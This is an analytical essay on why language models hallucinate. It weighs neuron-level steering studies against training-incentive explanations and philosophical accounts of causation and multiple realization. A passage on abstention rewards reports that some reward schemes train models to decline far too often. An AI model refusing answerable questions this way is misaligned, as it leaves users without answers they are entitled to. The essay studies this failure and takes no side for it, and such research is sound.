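Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They steered four models on four datasets and found no significant advantage over the control interventions in any of the 16 combinations. Intervening on selected neurons shifted the outcome by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random ones. Some comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could have missed a real effect.

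Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect on open-ended questions, but switching off H-neurons lowered accuracy, when it should raise it if those neurons cause hallucination. Gemma 3 4B answered 49.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no intervention, 47.2% with nine H-neurons switched off, and 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers switched off.

This could still be consistent with over-compliance, because the scoring counted refusals as errors. Suppose we ask the model 1,000 questions. The numbers in the middle columns of this table are invented, but either outcome would produce the observed accuracy.

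| | Correct | False | Declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 496 | 484 | 20 | 0.496 |
| Suppression makes the model cautious | 472 | 428 | 100 | 0.472 |
| Suppression damages its recall | 472 | 508 | 20 | 0.472 |

Accuracy drops in both cases, but false statements fall by 56 in the cautious case and rise by 24 in the damaged one, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the model hallucinated more or less. If the cautious case is the real one, the neurons help the model give answers in general, since suppressing them also removes 24 correct answers.

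The amplification results are some evidence about which case is real. If the neurons encouraged answering, doubling their activity should turn some refusals into guesses, a few of which would be right. But accuracy fell slightly under amplification too, to 49.0%. The same happened with MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, on BioASQ, where accuracy was 48.6% with no intervention, 47.7% under suppression and 46.7% under amplification. Small losses in both directions look more like the effect of a general disturbance than of turning one tendency up and down. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the models' other abilities suffered, which they call the most important follow-up.

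The researchers nevertheless conclude that the experiment confirms causal control beyond random baselines. Their significance test compared suppressing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. On TriviaQA, switching off random neurons accounted for 1.4 points of the 2.4-point change. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as large a shift as the H-neurons produced.

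The best evidence that suppressing selected neurons can prevent false statements comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, which searched Qwen2.5-32B for separate neurons associated with false content in each part of a reference. Switching off 224 neurons associated with false titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off 78 neurons associated with false author names raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered both shares.

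These experiments used only about 100 references per condition, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. Suppressing the neurons for false years and venues made years and venues slightly less accurate. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs (the identifiers of published papers) from 54.6% to 2.4%, so the model was failing at much more than titles. Some of these neurons probably do contribute to false titles and names, but they offer little support for over-compliance as a common mechanism, since the team found them separately for each field.

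### Choosing among correlated neurons

Suppose that two neurons always have the same activity, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2 between them. The regression could give one neuron a weight of 2 and the other 0, or give each a weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 2 either way, so tiny accidents in the data determine which neurons keep a nonzero weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4 for the first option and 2 for the second, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

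If two neurons predict errors equally well but only one affects the answer, an L1 regression may well select the other. Switching that neuron off won't change the answer. This could explain why some of the interventions failed even if some neurons do cause hallucination.

Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 H-neurons across three datasets had such a near-duplicate, meaning a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression hadn't selected. They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data, and the resulting sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for Natural Questions. When they switched from L1 to L2 regularization and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the H-neurons remained, and none did on Natural Questions.

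The size of the set also depends on the penalty. *Week 2* reports that a weaker penalty in Gemma 3 4B gave 219 H-neurons instead of 38 and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight in the smaller set fell to fifth place in the larger one. By itself, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.590, while another neuron reached 0.703. According to the official code page, thunlp's *H-Neurons*, an L2 classifier is typically 1–3% more accurate and is recommended for anyone who only wants a detector. So the small number of neurons is largely a result of the method, and using more of them improves prediction.

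Vankadaru and colleagues show that the information that predicts hallucination is spread widely across neurons. They ranked the neurons of a single layer by how well each predicted hallucination. The best-ranked neurons clearly beat random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best probe. So the original comparison, in which nine chosen neurons easily beat nine random ones, doesn't show that the signal is located in those nine.

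A different selection method can make the sets more stable. For the fake references, the researchers combined the L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. No neuron passed when they shuffled the labels. This guards against selecting neurons because of chance patterns in the sample, but not against selecting neurons that correlate with fake references without causing them.

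### One mechanism or several

Contrary to the over-compliance account, Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination has no universal signature and that each domain involves its own population of neurons. They trained H-neuron classifiers in six domains on five models with three to eight billion parameters, then tested every classifier in every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

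The drop is large and appears in all five models, but the domains differ in more than subject matter:

| Domain | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Identify a court's holding | Five options |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | Three labels |
| Science | School science questions | Four options |
| Morality | Judge an action | Two labels |
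| Code | Decide whether code is vulnerable | Two labels |

"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer. A model that labels a neutral financial sentence "positive" has made a mistake, but few people would call that a hallucination, because the model hasn't invented anything. So some of the failure to transfer may come from differences between inventing facts and misclassifying text.

The transfer results also suggest that format matters. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured logical reasoning, but they are also the only two domains with conventional multiple-choice questions. When Cavus and colleagues changed the subject but kept short free-text answers, a classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on biomedical questions. Transfer can also fail within a single subject. Vankadaru and colleagues, using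 Llama-3.1-8B, trained detectors on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.82 in the two directions. Detectors trained on questions about biomedical research reached only 0.54–0.59 on those exams.

Some transfers scored well below chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, and Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the two domains have opposed mechanisms. A bias towards one label could produce the same score. Suppose the model answers "yes" too often on code questions, so most of its errors there are "yes" answers, and answers "no" too often on moral questions. A classifier that had only learned to flag "yes" would then rank correct moral answers as more likely to be errors than incorrect ones. The test also had only 66 examples.

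Finding different neurons in different domains is also weak evidence that the domains have different mechanisms. When Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the selection within a domain and changed only the random seed, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.467. If each run selected 100 neurons, two runs would share about 64. The sets for law and finance would have to differ much more than two runs within a domain do to suggest different mechanisms, and even then the regression might have selected different members of the same correlated groups.

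The fake references provide better evidence against a single signal, because their subject and overall format stay the same. Probes trained on one field of a reference reached AUROCs of 0.81–0.92 on that field but only 0.46–0.59 on the others. However, a list of authors and a year are very different kinds of text, so a probe can fail to transfer between them even when the errors have the same cause.

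### How much of the claim is established

Several teams have confirmed that the activity of small sets of neurons predicts whether a question is one the model reliably answers correctly or one it reliably gets wrong. It is still uncertain what these neurons respond to, and unfamiliarity is at least as plausible as over-compliance.

An experiment on one model, with random neurons for comparison, established that scaling the H-neurons changes how often the model accepts false premises and follows misleading passages. Nobody has shown that scaling them changes how often a model invents facts, so they don't yet meet the conditions for being part of the mechanism of hallucination.

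The claim that the signal is located in a particular handful of neurons is probably wrong, because so many other neurons carry the same information. Whether the signal is general remains open. It transfers between sets of short factual questions, but the over-compliance account requires broader transfer. The failures elsewhere come from tasks too dissimilar to show that each domain has its own mechanism.

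The most useful next experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could scale the H-neurons on TriviaQA, count correct, false and declined answers separately, and then repeat this with random neurons and with the unselected neurons that correlate most strongly with the H-neurons. If over-compliance causes hallucination, suppressing the H-neurons should turn false answers into admissions of ignorance.

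## Training incentives and internal circuits as explanations at different levels

The best-known explanation of hallucination is about training incentives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their explanation doesn't mention neurons, features or any other part of a model. It covers two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant.

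### Why imitating true text still produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will usually make errors even if its training data contains no false statements. The proof is not trivial, because some models never err. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training text, but both are bad at imitating language in general.

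The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A classifier has to tell which are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that:

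error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- The sorting error is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. It counts double because the random errors make up only half the test. If the classifier accepts an error, the model produces that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.
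- The ratio of valid responses to possible errors is tiny for a question about a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"). For a yes-or-no question the ratio is so large that this bound is useless, and multiple-choice questions need a separate theorem.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the classifier accepts. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

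Suppose the training text always answers questions about birthdays. A model always gives the correct birthday for 80% of the people it is asked about, and for the other 20% it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true ones. The rejected true dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the sorting error is 0.10. The model's calibration error δ is 0, so its error rate must be at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The actual rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

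Now suppose the model replies "I don't know" about the unfamiliar 20%. It makes no errors, but it gives a probability of 1 to a reply that never occurs in its training text. This raises δ to 0.20, and the bound falls below zero. Under the theorem, then, a model can avoid hallucinating about facts it hasn't learned, but only by departing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

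### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers can estimate how much a base model will get wrong from its training text:

singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of training examples

Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Sixty famous people account for 800 of them, and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next mention would be of someone new at about 20%. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can infer that there are probably many others they haven't seen.

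A model that remembers all 200 of those birthdays perfectly will still have to guess the birthdays of people who never appeared in the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on models forgetting facts they saw only once.

The full bound subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate. With *N* training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (possible errors per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

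With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples, the minimum falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples.

The theorem does not explain errors about the capital of Australia, because training text names most capitals many times and their singleton rate is close to zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss a harder case, references to publications, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. People cite the same publications repeatedly, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references.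 The researchers suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

They class this as a "poor model" error, along with miscounting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, perhaps because it reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. They also list false training text, unusual prompts and very hard computations as sources of error. The same inequality applies to many of these errors, but different mechanisms may produce them.

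### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

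OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last column, which is not in the summary, shows correct answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

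A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many false statements.

The researchers propose telling the model how a test penalizes errors. If the test-setter wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

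How a benchmark would change a model is less clear. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence models through developers, who use scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. The table also shows that public benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because both models came from the same company and faced much the same leaderboards, but one declined to answer 52 times as often as the other.

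The 2026 article adds an experiment on four leading models of the time. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the technique improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the improvement there didn't come from declining. The experiment shows that ranking models by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a technique that reduces errors, but not that this is why any existing model hallucinates.

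### Criticism and experiments with rewards

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues instead that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer architecture and that incentives affect only its surface expression. But that surface expression includes whether a model invents a birthday or declines to give one, which is the behavior we want to explain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a more moderate view: limits on learning and flawed data guarantee some errors, and incentives amplify them. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, an incentive that benchmarks don't capture.

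Another difficulty is what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text is sampled. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 theorem can use ordinary truth instead, but only by assuming that the training text contains no errors, so it does not cover misinformation.

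According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to false statements, the model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for not declining to answer, but do not separate them empirically. *Are Fake Citations* proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs between them.

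The most direct way to test the role of rewards is to change them, and several groups have done this. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a binary scheme, which penalizes wrong answers and admissions of ignorance equally, with a ternary scheme, which penalizes only wrong answers. Models trained under the binary scheme soon almost never declined to answer, while those trained under the ternary scheme continued to decline some questions.

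During training, the model answers each question several times, and responses that score above the group's average are strengthened. If the model gives one correct answer and five wrong ones, and declines twice, the binary scheme scores each correct answer 1 and every other response −1, for an average of −0.75. Declining is below that average, so it becomes less likely. The ternary scheme scores declining as 0, which is above the new average of −0.5, so declining becomes more likely.

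The ternary scheme can also teach a model to decline far too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that on many questions the model produces only wrong answers and refusals. Declining then always earns an above-average reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives failures of this sort mathematically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining worked better, reducing wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

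These experiments are good evidence that rewards in post-training can determine how often a model guesses. They are weaker evidence about why a particular commercial chatbot guesses, since that also depends on how its developers trained it. Rewards for guessing in post-training also can't explain why base models invent things, because base models haven't been through post-training.

### The argument that no model can be free of hallucination

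Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for a much more sweeping conclusion. They say that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question on which its output differs from the one correct output. Their proof runs as follows:

1. List all the models of some kind, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on. List all possible questions in the same way.
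2. Define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

With a small change to the second step, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. A single model counts as a list of one, so the result applies to any computable model.

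The theorem of Xu and colleagues is correct, but it doesn't explain any particular error. They choose the "correct" answers in their proof to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't explain why a model would name Sydney rather than Canberra as Australia's capital. The theorem applies equally to a pocket calculator. Their definition also counts declining to answer as hallucinating unless declining is the correct output. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a database, does sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". By that definition the program hallucinates, even though it never states a falsehood.

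A model can also make infinitely many errors that are too rare to matter. If it failed on every question longer than a billion words and on no others, its possible errors would be infinite, but no user would ever see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title.

### Earlier causes and working parts

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) describe the statistical, computability and post-training accounts as complementary. Whether a circuit account also complements them depends on what kind of explanation each one gives.

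The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological from constitutive explanations, and Craver built his account of mechanisms on the constitutive kind. The claim that developers rewarded a model for guessing is etiological, because the rewards came before the user's question and can affect the answer only through the weights they shaped. A circuit account is constitutive, because it describes what the model's parts do as it produces the answer.

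The error bounds are a third kind of explanation, a mathematical one. In Marc Lange's example of this kind, a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, however she tries, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Similarly, any calibrated model must make errors about patternless facts it hasn't seen, however it works. Because this limit holds for every possible mechanism, we can't use it to identify the one a particular model has.

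Fred Dretske further distinguished between triggering and structuring causes. Suppose a visitor presses a doorbell and the garden lights come on. Pressing the button is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the button switch on the lights instead of ringing the bell, such as an electrician's mistake years earlier. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, the question was the triggering cause, and the structuring cause was the training that made such questions lead to an invented answer rather than a refusal. That training may have rewarded guessing, but nobody has traced this error to those rewards.

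### Two meanings of "level"

"Level" has at least two relevant meanings, and a training incentive is not a higher-level explanation than a circuit in either of them, though people often describe it as one.

The computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices as decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. The paper also applies the levels to deception. The computational level covers what counts as lying and which inputs lead to it, the algorithmic level covers how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and the implementation level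 covers which circuits carry out the deception.

Marr's levels are three descriptions of one system. Craver, in *Levels*, contrasts them with levels of mechanism, which relate a whole to its parts. A component is at a lower level than a mechanism if its activity contributes to what the mechanism does. In a mouse learning a maze, the hippocampus is a component of the spatial memory system, synapses are components of the hippocampus, and certain receptors are components of the synapses. These levels exist only within one mechanism. The hippocampus is neither above nor below a part of the kidney, because neither is part of the other.

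For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron in a trained model is at a lower level of mechanism than the reward that shaped it, since a neuron isn't part of a reward. The reward doesn't describe the trained model either, but it may help explain why a system computes one thing rather than another, a question Marr placed at the computational level. The table sorts some explanations of why a model invents a birthday.

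| Explanation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Calibrated models must err on patternless facts they haven't seen | Mathematical limit |
| Training rewarded guesses more than admissions of ignorance | Etiological, structuring cause |
| A user asked for the birthday of an obscure person | Etiological, triggering cause |
| The model answers even when its best guess is unlikely to be right | Description at Marr's computational level |
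| Certain features suppress the features that would start a refusal | Constitutive, at a lower level of mechanism |

### Does the lower level do all the work?

Someone might still object that the neurons are what really produce the answer, so everything else is just a manner of speaking. Jaegwon Kim gave the classic form of this worry in an argument about minds and brains. Applied to a model with a tendency to guess, it goes like this:

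1. The tendency to guess supervenes on the model's internal activity and weights. It can't change unless they do.
2. On any occasion, the internal activity and weights are enough to cause the answer.
3. The tendency isn't identical to any particular pattern of activity and weights.
4. Answers don't routinely have two separate and sufficient causes.
5. So the tendency doesn't cause the answer.

The argument applies only to descriptions of the same system at different levels of analysis. It doesn't rule out the training reward as a cause, because earlier and later causes in the same chain don't compete. When one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, the first two both help bring down the third. The argument also doesn't rule out a whole circuit as a cause in favour of its individual neurons. Craver quotes Kim's own remark that an assembly of thousands of neurons has causal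 powers that its constituent neurons lack.

Stephen Yablo's reply to Kim is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring it about but no irrelevant detail. He imagines a pigeon that pecks at anything red and is shown a scarlet triangle, which it pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's redness is the better cause to cite. Likewise, if a model would have guessed under thousands of slightly different patterns of activity, its tendency to guess is a more proportional cause of the guess than the exact pattern. Citing only the fact that the model had been trained would be too general, like saying the pigeon pecked because the triangle was coloured.

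James Woodward replies that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Showing that the tendency to guess does nothing would require changing it while holding all the internal activity and weights fixed, which the first premise makes impossible. Woodward's looser notion of an intervention lets the tendency change together with whatever it supervenes on. If the answers then change in the same way no matter how we change the tendency, the tendency is a cause. Like Craver's test, such an experiment can't separate the tendency's contribution from that of the neurons, but someone deciding which variable to cite only needs to know which one predicts the effect across all its realizations.

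### When the reward is the better cause to cite

Suppose researchers train 20 copies of a model with a reward for accuracy alone, changing only the random seed. Given 1,000 questions they can't answer, each copy guesses on 880 to 920 of them, but the neurons involved differ from copy to copy. Another 20 copies, trained with a penalty for wrong answers, each guess on 180 to 220. The reward explains this gap better than a list of neurons from one copy in the first group. The reward differs between the groups and leads to about the same amount of guessing whichever neurons are involved, while the list doesn't apply to the other 19 copies.

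The training reward is a poor explanation of why a model invented a birthday for one obscure person and declined to give one for another. The model had the same training in both cases, so the explanation has to come from the two prompts and how the model processed them. A list of neurons with their activations might help, but a description of what the neurons do would usually give a more suitable level of detail.

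Citing the reward as an explanation for the guessing is justified only if changing the reward reliably changes the guessing. *TruthRL* and *KARL* provide evidence of this for the models they trained. If half of the 20 accuracy-trained copies had learned to decline, the reward would still be relevant, but the explanation would also need to include whatever distinguished the copies that declined from those that guessed.

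### A test for rivalry

Two accounts compete only if they answer the same contrastive question and predict different results for some intervention. As their proponents state them, the incentive account and the default-refusal circuit answer different questions, so they don't compete. The incentive account explains why models trained in a certain way guess rather than decline, while the circuit explains why a model answered a question about one name and declined to answer about another. Both could be true, since a reward for guessing might work by weakening the features that start a refusal.

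We can turn them into rivals by making both answer one question, which is why a model invents answers about people it knows nothing about instead of declining:

- The low-bar account: the model correctly registers that the name is unfamiliar, but its training rewarded it for answering anyway.
- The misrecognition account: the model wrongly registers the name as familiar, and would decline if it didn't.

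Some evidence already supports the low-bar account. In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues scored models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The simplest explanation is that the models had been giving answers they could identify as probably wrong. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They must have been too confident about many of their errors, as the misrecognition account would predict, though learned misinformation would have the same effect.

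A sharper experiment would combine a change in the reward with a change inside the model:

1. Train two copies of a model on the same questions. In the first copy, wrong answers and refusals both score 0. In the second, refusals score 0 and wrong answers score −1.
2. Ask both about 100 new, unfamiliar people. Suppose the first copy invents 70 answers and the second invents 20.
3. Ask the second copy again, but hold its "known entity" features at the values they had in the first copy for the same questions.

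According to the low-bar account, the second copy should still invent about 20 answers, because the penalty raised its bar for answering without changing recognition. According to the misrecognition account, it should go back to inventing about 70, because the penalty could only have helped by correcting the recognition features. If it invents 45, the penalty probably worked about equally through the higher bar and the corrected features.

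The researchers would have to check that the features still separate familiar from unfamiliar names after the extra training, since otherwise the third step would transfer meaningless values. They should also ask both copies about people the original model knew well. If the second copy declines those questions too, it has only learned to refuse, and the fall from 70 to 20 is little evidence for or against either account.

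## Whether one kind of falsehood can have many mechanisms

In the earlier example, 20 copies of a model were trained with a reward for accuracy alone, and each guesses with different neurons. We could say that their guesses have 20 mechanisms, or one mechanism built in 20 ways. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s, mostly using pain and money as examples. They call a higher-level kind, such as pain, multiply realizable if different lower-level mechanisms (its realizers) can produce it.

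### Pain and money

The debate began in 1967, when Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, attacked the theory that every mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. His argument about pain runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a brain state, there is one state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain.
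3. Brains as different as theirs are very unlikely to share such a state.
4. So pain is probably not a brain state.

Putnam admitted that evolution might have produced the same state more than once. Octopus and mammal eyes developed from different kinds of cells, yet their structures are almost identical. But the theory covered all mental states, so it would fail if even one of them, such as hunger, had different physical bases in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by how it connects sensory inputs, other states and behaviour, whatever it is made of.

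Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good:

1. Economics reduces to physics only if each kind of thing in its laws corresponds, by a law of nature, to a physical kind.
2. Monetary exchanges are a kind in economics, because generalizations such as Gresham's law hold for them.
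3. People exchange money by handing over strings of shell beads, handing over dollar bills or signing cheques, so only a long list of unrelated physical events would cover every exchange.
4. A list like that is not a physical kind.
5. So economics doesn't reduce to physics.

Fodor still thought that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and that science should explain the physical mechanism by which each one conforms to the economic law. He denied only that the mechanism must be the same each time. He also warned against dividing money into as many kinds as it has physical forms in order to make economics match physics, because economists would then have no generalizations left to state. A researcher who defined a new type of falsehood for every circuit would have the same problem.

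### Kim's jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that pain has many realizers but draws the opposite conclusion from Fodor's. "Jade" covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined a million pieces of jade, all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they shouldn't regard "jade is green" as well confirmed. Dividing emeralds into African and non-African ones doesn't create this problem, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

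Kim applies the same reasoning to pain:

1. A kind is fit for scientific laws only if findings about some of its members give us reason to expect the same of the others.
2. Regularities about pain hold because of the physical mechanisms that realize it.
3. If humans and Martians have unrelated mechanisms for pain, findings about human pain give us no reason to expect the same of Martian pain.
4. So pain in general isn't fit for scientific laws, and each type of creature needs its own theory.

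If Kim is right, a finding about hallucination in one model may not apply to another. Suppose a warning that wrong answers lose points halves the number of birthdays a model invents. We could expect the warning to work on a second model only if we had reason to think it invents birthdays in a similar way.

But different realizers don't always prevent generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. It is something different in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet heat flows from a hot gas to a cold solid just as it does from a hot solid to a cold gas. Brittleness, like jade, supports fewer generalizations. Colin Klein points out that discoveries about brittle steel seldom apply to brittle glass.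 To learn whether hallucination is more like temperature or brittleness, researchers have to check whether results carry over from one mechanism to another.

Fodor's later defence leaves the status of such generalizations unclear. Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) finds that Fodor wavers between an epistemological claim, about what we can know, and a metaphysical one, about what laws the world contains. If the claim is only epistemological, a complete map of a model's neurons might make talk of "guessing" unnecessary, whereas if it is metaphysical, the map would still leave out a real pattern.

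### Different ways of doing the same thing

Other critics doubt that the realizers are as different as Putnam and Fodor assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. A coarse enough description puts a human and an octopus in the same mental state, even though no two brains are ever in the same state when described finely enough. They hold that this mismatch disappears when we describe mental states and brains at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would make little sense if the two species had unrelated mechanisms.

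The same mismatch arises when someone describes a model's behaviour broadly, as "inventing an answer", but its internals in detail, as a list of 38 numbered neurons. The behaviour is then bound to have many mechanisms. It is good advice to describe both at the same level of detail, but there is no rule for deciding when the levels match.

Lawrence Shapiro asks instead which differences matter. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove a cork in the same way. So do a steel one and an aluminium one, because both metals are rigid enough. Shapiro presents defenders of multiple realization with a dilemma. If two realizers share the properties that let them perform their function, they aren't really different. If they don't, little will be true of both except dull facts, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

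Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned this idea into a test, which they call the Official Recipe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, two things are different realizations of one kind only if they meet conditions that amount to these:

- Same function: the higher-level science puts them in one kind.
- Different realizers: the lower-level science puts them in different kinds.
- Relevance: the differences between the realizers are part of how each performs the shared function.
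- Excess: the differences between the realizers go beyond any differences in how they perform it.

Camera eyes and compound eyes count as two realizers of one function. In a well-known experiment, researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the two groups differed in what they could do as well as in how they did it, so this was not one function with two realizers. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they argue that genuine cases of multiple realization are too rare to justify the independence of the special sciences.

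Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, reply that such cases are common even within our own species. Part of their evidence comes from the visual cortex. Cells there respond to lines at particular angles, and their arrangement varies from one macaque to the next. A small percentage of the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals also appear or disappear over months in adult animals. Aizawa and Gillett acknowledge that neuroscientists can't yet connect these differences to a particular psychological ability, so the evidence establishes variation but not the relevance that Polger and Shapiro require.

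Their conceptual replies are better. Gillett objects that Shapiro looks for the realizing and the realized property in the same object, whereas mechanistic explanations relate a whole to its parts. An ion channel lets potassium through a cell membrane because of the properties and positions of several proteins, none of which could do this alone. Aizawa adds that differences between parts can compensate for each other. A room measuring 2 by 6 metres and one measuring 3 by 4 differ in length, which affects area, but both have an area of 12 square metres. Cases like this escape Shapiro's dilemma because the realizers differ in properties that contribute to the result, yet the result is the same.

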